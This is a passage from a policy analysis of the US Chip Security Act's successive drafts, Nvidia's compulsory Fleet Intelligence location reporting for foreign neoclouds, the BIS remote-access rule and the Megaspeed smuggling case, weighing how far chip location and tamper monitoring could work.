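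In a second stage, the Commerce and Defense departments would study additional features within a year, including "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and the methods O'Grady had cited for modifying illicitly acquired chips. If the Secretary judged a feature appropriate, Commerce would have two more years to require it. The first stage belongs on rung 4 of the ladder of intrusiveness, because a government would receive some of the findings. The second stage could have led to rungs 5 and 6. It was a weaker form of Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which Reuters covered in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

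By mid-July 2025 a much softer text was in circulation, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). (An ANS, or amendment in the nature of a substitute, replaces the whole text of a bill.) It doubled the first deadline to one year and listed acceptable methods:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- certification by an American company, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all the chips and has kept them under continuous, secure control
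- timed pings from a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Secretary finds can verify location "with significant confidence"

The original bill required manufacturers to ensure that chips were "outfitted with" a security mechanism, while the July draft required only that chips be "secured by" one. In-person inspections can therefore satisfy the later wording without any change to the chip. The draft also appears to remove workload checks and changes to functionality from the list of features to study, and neither is in the 2026 text described below.

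The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version of the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a critical post by a blogger who wants a stricter law, quotes its main provisions. Under this version, exporters would no longer need to verify where a chip is, only whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". This makes pings more practical, because locating a chip to within several hundred kilometres is often enough to rule out China.

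The committee also changed what companies must report, which matters more for tamper monitoring. Under the 2025 wording, if a thousand chips in Malaysia missed their check-ins, the exporter might have nothing to report, since a missed check-in is hardly credible information that the chips have moved. Under the March 2026 wording, the exporter would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. Missed check-ins would therefore be reportable if they continued after a reasonable time for repairs.

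Three months later, Huizenga made this duty optional in his text for the House defence bill, dated 28 June. That text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), replaces the March version's "includes" with "may include", so Commerce would decide whether the final regulations contain the reporting requirement.

| Version | Chips covered | Permitted methods | What BIS must hear about | Later features |
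| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As introduced, May 2025 | Advanced AI chips and computers containing them | Any that verify location | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce must require any it judges appropriate |
| Draft substitute, July 2025 | The same, but only if marketed for AI data centres | Audit, certification by an American company, ping, or another method Commerce accepts | The same | Commerce must require any it judges appropriate, after a narrower study |
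| House committee, March 2026 | Advanced AI chips | Audit, attestation, ping, or another method Commerce accepts | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, and evidence of tampering | Commerce may require them |
| Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 | AI chips for data centres, excluding ordinary processors and network switches | The same, with attestation also open to foreign companies that Commerce trusts | The same as in March, but only if Commerce chooses | Commerce may require them |

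The Senate put the Chip Security Act into its own defence package in July 2026, and its wording may differ from Huizenga's. The Senate version still seems to allow a choice of methods. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, described the bill as allowing inspections, company attestations or pings.

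With that choice, the Act would not necessarily require any chip to report remotely. Commerce could rely on audits, and Rehman criticizes the bill for calling for "periodic" audits rather than random or short-notice ones. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare, as the smuggler in the CNAS case did.

Huizenga's amendment lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company could probably certify its own data centre in Ireland, while a new GPU-rental firm in Johor might have to accept pings. The amendment also requires Commerce to work out how the rules would apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and to allow flexibility there. That could help where the law restricts data exports, but a report to BIS from mainland China would probably still need official Chinese approval.

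### The clause on kill switches

The clause that supporters cite against Nvidia was not in Cotton's original and first appeared in the July 2025 draft. That version bars reading the Act as "directing" the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means disabling a chip outside an approved area.

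The draft disclaiming kill switches is dated 15 July, 16 days before the CAC summoned Nvidia and three weeks before Reber's post arguing against them, so neither event can have prompted the clause. Earlier complaints from industry are a likelier cause. Huizenga said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the Trump administration, but he did not say which changes came from whom.

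Other changes match the objections closely enough to suggest the same origin. Reber argued that nobody could patch a flaw built into hardware, and neither the July 2025 draft nor the June 2026 amendment directs Commerce to require new hardware for location checks. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy feared that attackers could find chips in sensitive American systems, and the June amendment excludes chips located in the United States. The bill also gained an annual review of foreign chips and a power for Commerce to waive the requirements, which addressed companies' worries about foreign competition, and audits for data centres that keep their machines off the internet.

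One late change, by contrast, gave cautious owners less protection, at least slightly. The July draft disclaimed any mechanism that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. By June 2026 the phrase had become "meaningfully undermine", which leaves room for mechanisms that add a small risk. The new wording is probably realistic, since any new program on a network adds some risk.

CAIS Action Fund claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause only clarifies that the Act does not order the Secretary to require a kill switch, without forbidding the Secretary from requiring one. CSIS also describes the draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process, which is stronger than the wording of either text.

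The difference could matter in the second stage, when Huizenga's amendment would have Commerce regularly study ways to improve the security mechanisms, including "any other method" the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Commerce could then require the improvements it chose. A future Secretary who wanted expiring licences might argue that the Act permits them even though it does not direct them. The amendment also preserves all of Commerce's existing enforcement powers under export-control law. A chipmaker could argue in court that Congress had shown its dislike of such features, and might well win, but a foreign buyer would be relying on an American court to interpret an ambiguous clause. An explicit prohibition beginning "The Secretary may not require" would remove most of the doubt.

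CAIS Action Fund's assurance that companies, not the government, would hold the location data has a similar gap. Since its first version, the bill has let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip that goes abroad, including its current location and end user. The June amendment lets Commerce demand the necessary information from almost anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or shipping the chips. Such a central list would make O'Grady's worry about theft serious. The bill doesn't require Commerce to create the list, but Rehman thinks it should, because the records could also help verify a future treaty on AI.

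### Whether the checks would work

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It wrote that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. In a letter that CAIS Action Fund quotes and disputes, several technology and semiconductor associations called for the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" first. They also pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks and so cannot answer a ping. ITI and the Software & Information Industry Association added that the requirements could make American companies less competitive.

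O'Grady's article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives more technical reasons than the associations' brief statements do. Some location methods rely on what the device reports about itself or on the layout of the network, both of which owners can easily fake. Measuring how long a device takes to reply is better, but he calls this method complex and often unreliable for finding a precise position. He is right about precision, but the 2026 versions of the bill no longer required it.

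His next objection, which CSET shares, is harder to answer. A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A server in Singapore could belong to Google or Microsoft, or to a shell company training a model for a Chinese owner. The original bill required exporters to report credible information about diversion to the wrong user, which would have covered such a case if someone learned of it. The main requirement in the 2026 versions covers only diversion to a destination of concern, so a shell company that keeps its chips in Singapore might pass every check. Location checks would still catch chips that physically move to China, but this gap limits what the Act could achieve.

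O'Grady also warns that the mechanisms would need extra components, use more power and slow the chips down, with serious effects across a large data centre. That might be true of special hardware, but a timed ping needs only an occasional signature from a chip that can already make one. Even a check that occupied a GPU for one second every hour would take less than 0.03% of its time. Maintaining the software and answering false alarms would probably cost much more than any lost computing power.

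The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives a partial estimate of the bill's costs. CBO expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at about $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total through 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. CBO does not mention inspectors to visit data centres whose chips have stopped reporting. If Commerce chose continuous monitoring, ten people with those other duties could not investigate many missed check-ins.

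CBO also found that the bill's direct orders to private companies would cost them less than $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats such costs as significant. CBO left out the cost of the security mechanisms themselves because federal budget rules do not count conditions for obtaining an export licence as orders to companies. It counted only the cost to unlicensed companies of giving Commerce information when asked.

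CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, contends that verification would let the United States sell more chips to friendly countries, because officials would no longer have to choose between refusing sales and tolerating smuggling. CBO, however, expects the bill to lead the government to refuse more licence applications. Both could happen if doubtful buyers were refused more often and trusted ones received larger shipments. The larger shipments are less certain because, under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce would only make recommendations on export rules for chips with the new mechanisms, and it could recommend no changes.

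### The H100 demonstrations

Supporters say engineers have already shown location checks working on AI chips. CAIS Action Fund reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100, and Dorsey also cites a demonstration on H100s in her Heritage Foundation commentary for the bill. These results are useful because a method that works on the H100 would not have to wait for new hardware.

But CAIS Action Fund's figure of about 50 miles for a ping's accuracy is of limited use without the test conditions. The group doesn't give the number of chips, their distance from the timing server or the quality of their network connections, and it doesn't say whether anyone tried to cheat. A test on a willing owner's chips in the same city as the server would be weak evidence of how accurately a ping could locate a reseller's chips in a provincial data centre with a poor connection.

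These gaps partly support the associations' request for a larger trial. CAIS Action Fund calls the request a "Catch-22" because the industry opposes deploying the checks and then cites the lack of deployment as a reason to wait. It also notes that chipmakers have a commercial motive for delay, since they earn money on a chip wherever it ends up. It cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024.

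But a trial need not delay everything else. Commerce could require pings for chips in a few countries where the smuggling risk is high, accept audits elsewhere, and compare the results after six months. Huizenga's amendment would allow this because it lets the requirements vary by region. It also sets aside time for preliminary work. An assessment would begin on the day the Act became law, and recommendations would be due to Congress within 210 days.

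### What Nvidia told Bill Foster

Foster, who has designed chips, spoke to MIT Technology Review about Nvidia's private views on 12 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, he said Nvidia representatives working with him on the technical details had told him the company could implement the bill's anti-smuggling measures. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to comment on or confirm his account.

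Foster co-sponsored the bill and has an interest in showing that it is practical, so his unsupported recollection deserves some caution. Newsroom America also doesn't make clear which measures the representatives meant. The bill accepts inspections and company attestations as well as pings, so they could have agreed that Nvidia could meet its requirements without agreeing that the company could reliably locate every exported GPU against its owner's wishes.

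But other evidence makes the account believable. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia had also previewed its own location software three months before the SIA called the requirements potentially infeasible.

Whether location checks are feasible depends on what they must achieve. Nvidia can already estimate the location of a machine whose owner cooperates, and engineers have apparently obtained timed replies from H100s in tests. The SIA is right that nobody has yet run such a system on chips all over the world. No one has shown that it would withstand a skilled owner with physical access to the hardware either, and full resistance may never be achievable. But Cotton's bill and Huizenga's amendment require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law, so neither requires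 the impossible. If pings did not work in some country, Commerce could send auditors there.

The SIA's claim of infeasibility is therefore a weak reason to reject the current bill. Even if every check worked, chipmakers would still dislike the bill because of their concerns about foreign customers' trust, cost and future additions. Those concerns deserve a separate answer, because a successful demonstration on an H100 would not address them. Foster said he had not asked Nvidia's representatives why the company did not adopt such tools voluntarily. Asking might have drawn out their real objection.

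Foster also said he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. This resembles the plan he described to Reuters in May 2025, and it would put chips on rung 5 if the licences expired. The current bill's clause on kill switches would not block it, since Congress can always pass another law. O'Grady and others were therefore right to worry that supporters of tracking would go on to ask for control, since Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, is already doing so before the tracking requirement has become law.

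### From the committee vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours a tougher policy towards China, had urged members to support it the day before in its *Action Alert* (2026). The committee announced its approval on the day of the vote, and CBO confirms the date. The margin comes from the list of official actions on a bill-tracking site, wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Some later accounts are wrong that no committee had approved the bill by June. The error may come from confusing the committee's approval with the next step, a vote by the full House, which the site did not yet show in mid-June.

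Supporters tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, rather than wait for separate votes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that the Office of Sen. Jim Banks posted on 15 July, said the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes to the NDAA, would include the Chip Security Act. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort. According to the report, all three bills faced significant opposition in the technology industry, and the Trump administration had not yet stated a public position.

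Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill that month (House Republicans, 2026). By early October the two chambers were reconciling their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

Opponents then focused on removing the chip provisions from the final text. In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften them, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Mills names only the AI Overwatch Act, so the companies may have cared more about the sales ban than about location checks. On 17 November *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column on a conservative website, argued for leaving out provisions that might harm the AI chip industry.

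The campaign against the Chip Security Act seems to have failed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip-export bills to the NDAA. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. The Senate had referred Cotton's bill, the Chip Security Act, to his committee in May 2025, and Newsroom America reported that it was one of three chip bills under consideration for the NDAA in November. Scott gave his approval three days after Nvidia said that it would require location-checking software at some foreign cloud companies.

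On 5 December the final text had not been published, and neither chamber had voted on it. If it follows Huizenga's amendment and the president signs it by the end of the month, Commerce will have until late July 2027 to send Congress its recommended methods, until late September to propose regulations and until the end of 2027 to finish them. Commerce could take until the end of 2030 to require any enhanced features. Rehman considers these periods dangerously long given how quickly AI is advancing, but points out that Commerce could act sooner.

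## Nvidia requires location checks at some foreign clouds, November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026, without waiting for Congress to act, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Nvidia described the software as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia would continue to check customers' sites after shipment to make sure products were still where they were permitted to be.

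Nvidia described the requirement in a few sentences of a press release that is mostly about other compliance measures, so interpreting it depends heavily on the wording. Nvidia wrote that customers would do the verifying for BIS audits, and did not say that BIS would receive the reports directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, writes that the records "feed" the audits, which could mean a live connection. More probably, a company facing an audit would download the service's signed inventory report and give it to the inspector.

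The 100,000 GPUs are fewer than the estimated 140,000 chips that smugglers took to China in 2024 alone. Many owners presumably enrolled because they wanted the dashboard, so the figure is weak evidence of how reluctant owners will behave.

### What Nvidia left out

Nvidia announced no function for disabling a GPU, and no penalty for a company that refuses to install the software or whose machines stop reporting. The requirement did not cover the large American clouds, or foreign buyers that use their GPUs themselves, such as a carmaker or a university.

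It also did not define its terms. An American neocloud with a data centre in Johor could plausibly argue that the requirement does not apply to it, and so could a Malaysian telephone company that rents out GPUs as a sideline.

Owners can choose what Fleet Intelligence sends. Unless Nvidia sets a minimum for what they must report, a neocloud could send only temperature readings every minute and claim to have complied. That minimum could not yet include the integrity check for Hopper chips.

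Nvidia gave some of the missing details in further statements over the next few days. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning* (2026) reports the last of these, from about 4 December.

| Question | Announcement of 30 November | Later statements, to 4 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to run the software? | Non-US neoclouds | No other group named, but chips' identity and location should be verifiable |
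| Who sees the results? | Customers, for BIS audits | A new Nvidia team will work with governments on possible diversions |
| When does the duty start? | No date | No date reported |
| What happens if reports stop? | Nothing stated | No penalty reported |
| Can anyone stop the GPU? | No such function announced | No such function reported |

The later framework is wider in one respect. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia now holds that manufacturers must follow export controls and ensure that their customers do too. Applied literally, this principle would cover every company that buys a server with an Nvidia GPU, not just neoclouds. But Nvidia has not turned it into a rule for any other group of buyers.

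### Smuggling cases and Megaspeed

Pressure on Nvidia had been growing all year. In March 2026 the Justice Department brought smuggling charges against three men tied to the server maker Super Micro, an Nvidia customer, including a co-founder. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks then asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Jensen Huang's remarks on smuggling had misled officials and influenced their decision to license chip sales to China. In June Huang declined to testify at a public hearing on AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026).

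By November Huang could no longer decline. American investigators suspected Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The press also reported an undisclosed relationship between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman (*Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026) that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

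On 24 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and several affiliates on its Entity List, which means they need a licence to buy sensitive American products. The listing drew criticism. *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Commerce apparently left out a clause that usually extends such restrictions to lower-end graphics cards and high-bandwidth memory.

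Nvidia announced its requirement six days later, on the eve of Huang's first interview with House investigators. The company had reportedly made enrolment a condition of partner status in Southeast Asia some weeks earlier, so the scandal probably explains the requirement's timing and wider reach better than it explains the idea.

### The remote-access rule

The Commerce Department had meanwhile changed the law. On 16 November BIS released a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later. In its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order has substituted for "artificial intelligence" in such documents.)

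One part of the rule concerns who uses the chips. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It doesn't matter where the Chinese company's staff are sitting, because the test is where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is

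12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The limit applies to the total computing power such companies can use at one data centre or across several linked ones. A data centre that was already over the limit has 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

Under the other part, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

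Fleet Intelligence helps with the second part but hardly at all with the first. If BIS licenses 5,000 GPUs for a building in Johor, location reports can help show that they are still in Johor. But suppose the building's owner rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, which is under the threshold, and later raises the number to 800, which is over it. The chips would not have moved, so their location reports would look the same. The health readings would show how hard each GPU was working, but not which customer was using it. In summarising the rule, BIS officials accordingly ask data centres and exporters for "robust due diligence" on customers and their owners, and do not mention location software.

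Nvidia's requirement and the government's rule also cover different places. A GPU-rental company in Amsterdam needs no licence under the five-country rule but would have to run Fleet Intelligence, because Nvidia's requirement applies to foreign neoclouds everywhere. American companies get easier treatment under both. Focusing limited attention abroad is understandable, since the reported diversions ran through Asian intermediaries, but an American address is weak evidence of an American owner. Chris McGuire, a former government official now at a think tank, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that US export controls do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. He thinks Megaspeed may have received some of its chips from one such firm, Aivres, the American affiliate of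 the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

Nvidia said it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide and backed legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis. Bloomberg, which Stanciuc cites, called the overhaul a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

### The Senate hearing

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Scott, the committee's chairman, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell the finished machines to data centres and cloud providers.

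Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as part of the remedy. Mollman and Feldman quote him as saying that Nvidia had developed and deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". A year earlier, the company had publicly introduced the software as a maintenance aid. The claim about detection is easier to defend than the one about prevention, because the software may deter a smuggler who expects someone to follow up a missing report, but it cannot stop anyone from moving a chip.

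But Huang added that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept the technology. If Nvidia requires it everywhere, a neocloud that refuses should get no more chips, and Nvidia will lose the sale. If Nvidia exempts countries that object, smugglers will know where to set up their next company. Huang's remark is compatible with either policy, and he may only have been warning the senators that the requirement would lose Nvidia some sales.

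Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about Nvidia's oversight of companies that rent out computing power, including to customers with possible links to China's military. Huang replied that identifying the final users was hard because "obviously they're not my customers". That is a fair description of the trade, but many neoclouds also have no sales contract with Nvidia, because they buy their machines from a server maker. To apply the new requirement to them, Nvidia could make enrolment a condition of partner status or tell server makers to supply only enrolled companies. It has not explained which it intends for neoclouds in general.

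Neither Scott's opening statement, as automatically transcribed in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), nor AFP's report of the hearing mentions kill switches. Scott spoke about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access from China. He asked whether the country could entrust its most sensitive technology to "supposedly American companies" without "perpetual oversight", which is a demand for more monitoring of Nvidia as much as of its customers. Senators were complaining that Nvidia had seen too little, whereas in August 2025 it had been defending itself against the charge that it could see and do too much inside other people's data centres.

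Elsewhere in Congress, Bill Foster is still pushing for remote control, with a plan to require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Nvidia's announcement does nothing to meet that demand.

### Would it have caught Megaspeed?

Megaspeed is the obvious test case for the new requirement, though it is still under investigation and disputes the allegations.

McGuire, drawing on the New York Times, writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly incorporated Singapore entity. Three weeks before that transfer, the Commerce Department had tightened its controls to block sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But Alibaba committed to being its main customer, and Megaspeed received billions of dollars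 in financing, which it spent on AI chips. Its suppliers needed no licence because it was, on paper, a Singapore company.

Location software would not have flagged any of this. If the chips were running in a Southeast Asian data centre on Alibaba's behalf, the software would have correctly reported that they were in a permitted location. Checking the company's accounts and shareholders would have been more useful.

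Fleet Intelligence should do better at detecting physical diversion, but the incident that aroused Nvidia's suspicion shows a gap. Huang told the senators that Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes, The Straits Times reports. A boxed server has no power, no network connection and no installed agent. Fleet Intelligence would have received nothing from those machines, just as it receives nothing from a machine that someone has shipped to Shenzhen.

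Nvidia could deal with this by requiring neoclouds to enrol each GPU within, say, 60 days of delivery. A server still in its box after that would be overdue, and an inspector would have a reason to ask for it by serial number. Without a deadline, a company can keep saying that it has not unpacked the server yet. Nvidia was also right to keep its site visits, because people in a warehouse noticed that something was wrong. They could have used software to identify which boxes to open.

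Refusing further sales is the natural penalty for a neocloud that stops reporting, and it requires no off-switch. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on an internal no-ship list, reportedly in June 2025, but McGuire writes that Megaspeed kept receiving AI chips from other Nvidia customers. A no-ship list that binds Nvidia but not the server makers is therefore a weak way to enforce a reporting requirement.

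The partial coverage also makes the requirement much less informative about chips that never enrol than about chips that enrol and then disappear. Nvidia presumably knows the serial number of every data-centre GPU it has sold. If every buyer had to enrol, a serial number that never appeared in the service would be a good lead. Under the present requirement, a GPU missing from the service could be in an American cloud, a European university or a smuggler's warehouse.

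McGuire says the episode illustrates the risks of leaving export-control enforcement to private companies. He wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres. Senators had pressed Huang for the number that went to Megaspeed and, in McGuire's judgement, got only evasive answers. A complete enrolment record would at least have made that number easier to establish.

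### Consent as a condition of purchase

The requirement doesn't contradict what Nvidia wrote about remote control in its August 2025 post. An owner who fails to report may lose access to new chips, but the chips it already has keep working.

Nvidia's position is harder to defend on consent, because Reber had defended only optional software. A neocloud must now run the software or do without Nvidia's GPUs. Many ordinary contracts impose similar conditions and are not usually called backdoors. A mortgage lender, for example, can require the borrower to insure the house. But a company that makes its living by renting out Nvidia GPUs has very few alternatives, so it has little freedom to refuse.

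A cloud company has even less choice over chips it already owns. Nvidia was calling the service "opt-in" when companies bought GPUs in early 2026. Nvidia has not said whether the requirement covers those chips. If it does, Nvidia will have changed the terms after the companies paid.

Nvidia has kept to the wording of its post, but it has dropped the condition that made the software easy to defend, which was that reporting was optional. The change came less than a year after the December 2025 preview, and a foreign buyer could reasonably wonder how long the assurance about kill switches will last. However, Nvidia made reporting compulsory by changing only its terms of business, whereas a kill switch would require new code, delivered in an update. An owner who reads the agent's code would have some chance of noticing the switch, at least if it was in the agent and not in the firmware.

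The service has moved from rung 2 (voluntary reports to the maker) to rung 4 (compulsory reports available to a government) on the ladder of intrusiveness. Rung 4 fits because a company must keep the records to show a government auditor, which makes them available to the government in every way that matters to the owner. One could still argue for rung 3, because Nvidia has not announced a direct feed to BIS.

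In the same press release, Nvidia announced a "Global Intelligence/National Security" team, which will not have reassured anyone who suspects American chips of spying. The team's members have worked in government and will deal with the intelligence and national security community. According to EconoTimes, the team will also track supply chains and coordinate with governments on possible diversions. Nvidia did not say whether the team will see Fleet Intelligence data, but it probably will, because a GPU that reports from the wrong country is the kind of diversion the team is meant to find. Nvidia could reassure customers by publishing what the team may look at and what it requires before it gives a customer's records to a government.

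### Buyers and other governments

International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells GPUs in the region most affected, set up an Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia after building a customer base there. Its vice president of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin on the day of the announcement that he understood the aim of the new US rules but was worried about "vilifying an entire region". He said honest customers who had already passed background checks now had to go through another layer of compliance. He could not yet say whether he would lose business or only see it slow down.

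But his complaint was about licensing, and he had no objection to the software. "If this can help us get approved over there by promising to implement it," he said, his company would do it. CNAS had proposed this bargain in 2024, with buyers accepting monitoring in return for easier access to chips. But BIS has not promised, in its summary of the rule, that an applicant who runs Fleet Intelligence will get a licence sooner or with fewer questions. If it did, much of the resistance among commercial buyers would probably disappear.

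Rudometkin also speaks as a seller, whereas the inventory, addresses and usage reported to Nvidia will be those of the Malaysian company that buys the servers. That company may want the chips badly enough not to mind, but Rudometkin's willingness doesn't prove that it will agree.

Governments in Southeast Asia have strong reasons to cooperate, whatever they think of the software. BIS threatens any country that tolerates evasion of the rule with measures such as import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system. A government that wants to come off the list of five needs to show that chips stay where they should, and location records would make that easier.

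Malaysia and Singapore had already begun policing the trade by other means. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips would need a permit. Earlier that year Singapore had charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would end up with the servers. Although neither measure requires chips to send reports, both would make such reports more useful, since a chip that disappears from a Johor data centre and turns up elsewhere may now be evidence of an offence that local inspectors have the power to investigate.

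The Gulf offers the clearest case of companies accepting reporting requirements in exchange for chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Commerce described the requirements only in general terms, so they could range from a periodic inventory to continuous remote checks. In return, the companies were allowed to buy a specific number of chips, whereas Nvidia has not offered the neoclouds a specific number. It is unclear whether Nvidia counts either company as a neocloud.

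The Indian news agency IANS reported the requirement the next morning in *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), without comment from any Indian official. Indian neoclouds are in much the same position as European ones. They have to run the software but can't expect it to free them from a licence requirement, because their countries are not among the five that BIS singled out.

That may make Europe harder to persuade than Malaysia. As with the F-35, a European government could object to depending on software that Americans control, even though Fleet Intelligence has no off-switch. If Washington ordered Nvidia to stop serving a European neocloud, the neocloud's GPUs would keep working, but it would lose the service it uses to prove their location and might also lose the right to buy more. A government worried about this could ask Nvidia to accept reports through a European verifier,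 with only the result of each check going to the United States.

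## What continuous tamper monitoring the objections leave possible

A European verifier would remove one objection, dependence on an American company, without giving up the reports. The other objections could be handled in a similar way. Between them, Nvidia, the trade associations, foreign buyers and Chinese officials have asked for chips that nobody else can disable, that have no hidden functions, report only what the owner knows about, send little data abroad, and don't depend on a single foreign verifier. These demands give engineers fairly clear limits to work within, although nobody has presented them together, and meeting them all might still not satisfy Beijing if it mainly wants leverage or independence.

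A verifier can look for five main signs of tampering or diversion: a signature that fails the check, changed firmware, a reply that takes too long, an unexplained jump in power or temperature readings, and no response at all.

### What each limit costs

A ban on remote disabling leaves all five signals intact, because none of them depends on what the verifier can do afterwards. The ban does rule out designs such as the one in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), in which many small security blocks across the chip each check for a valid licence. The verifier loses leverage as a result, because under that design a diverted chip eventually stops working and an honest owner has a strong reason to stay in touch with the licence issuer. Without such a design, a contract or a law has to give owners that reason.

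Better engineering is unlikely to remove this objection to remote disabling. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveyed 20 mechanisms and concluded that the main obstacle to remote disabling is political, because many states will not accept the leverage it gives whoever controls the switch. Researchers have suggested that several countries share control of it, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

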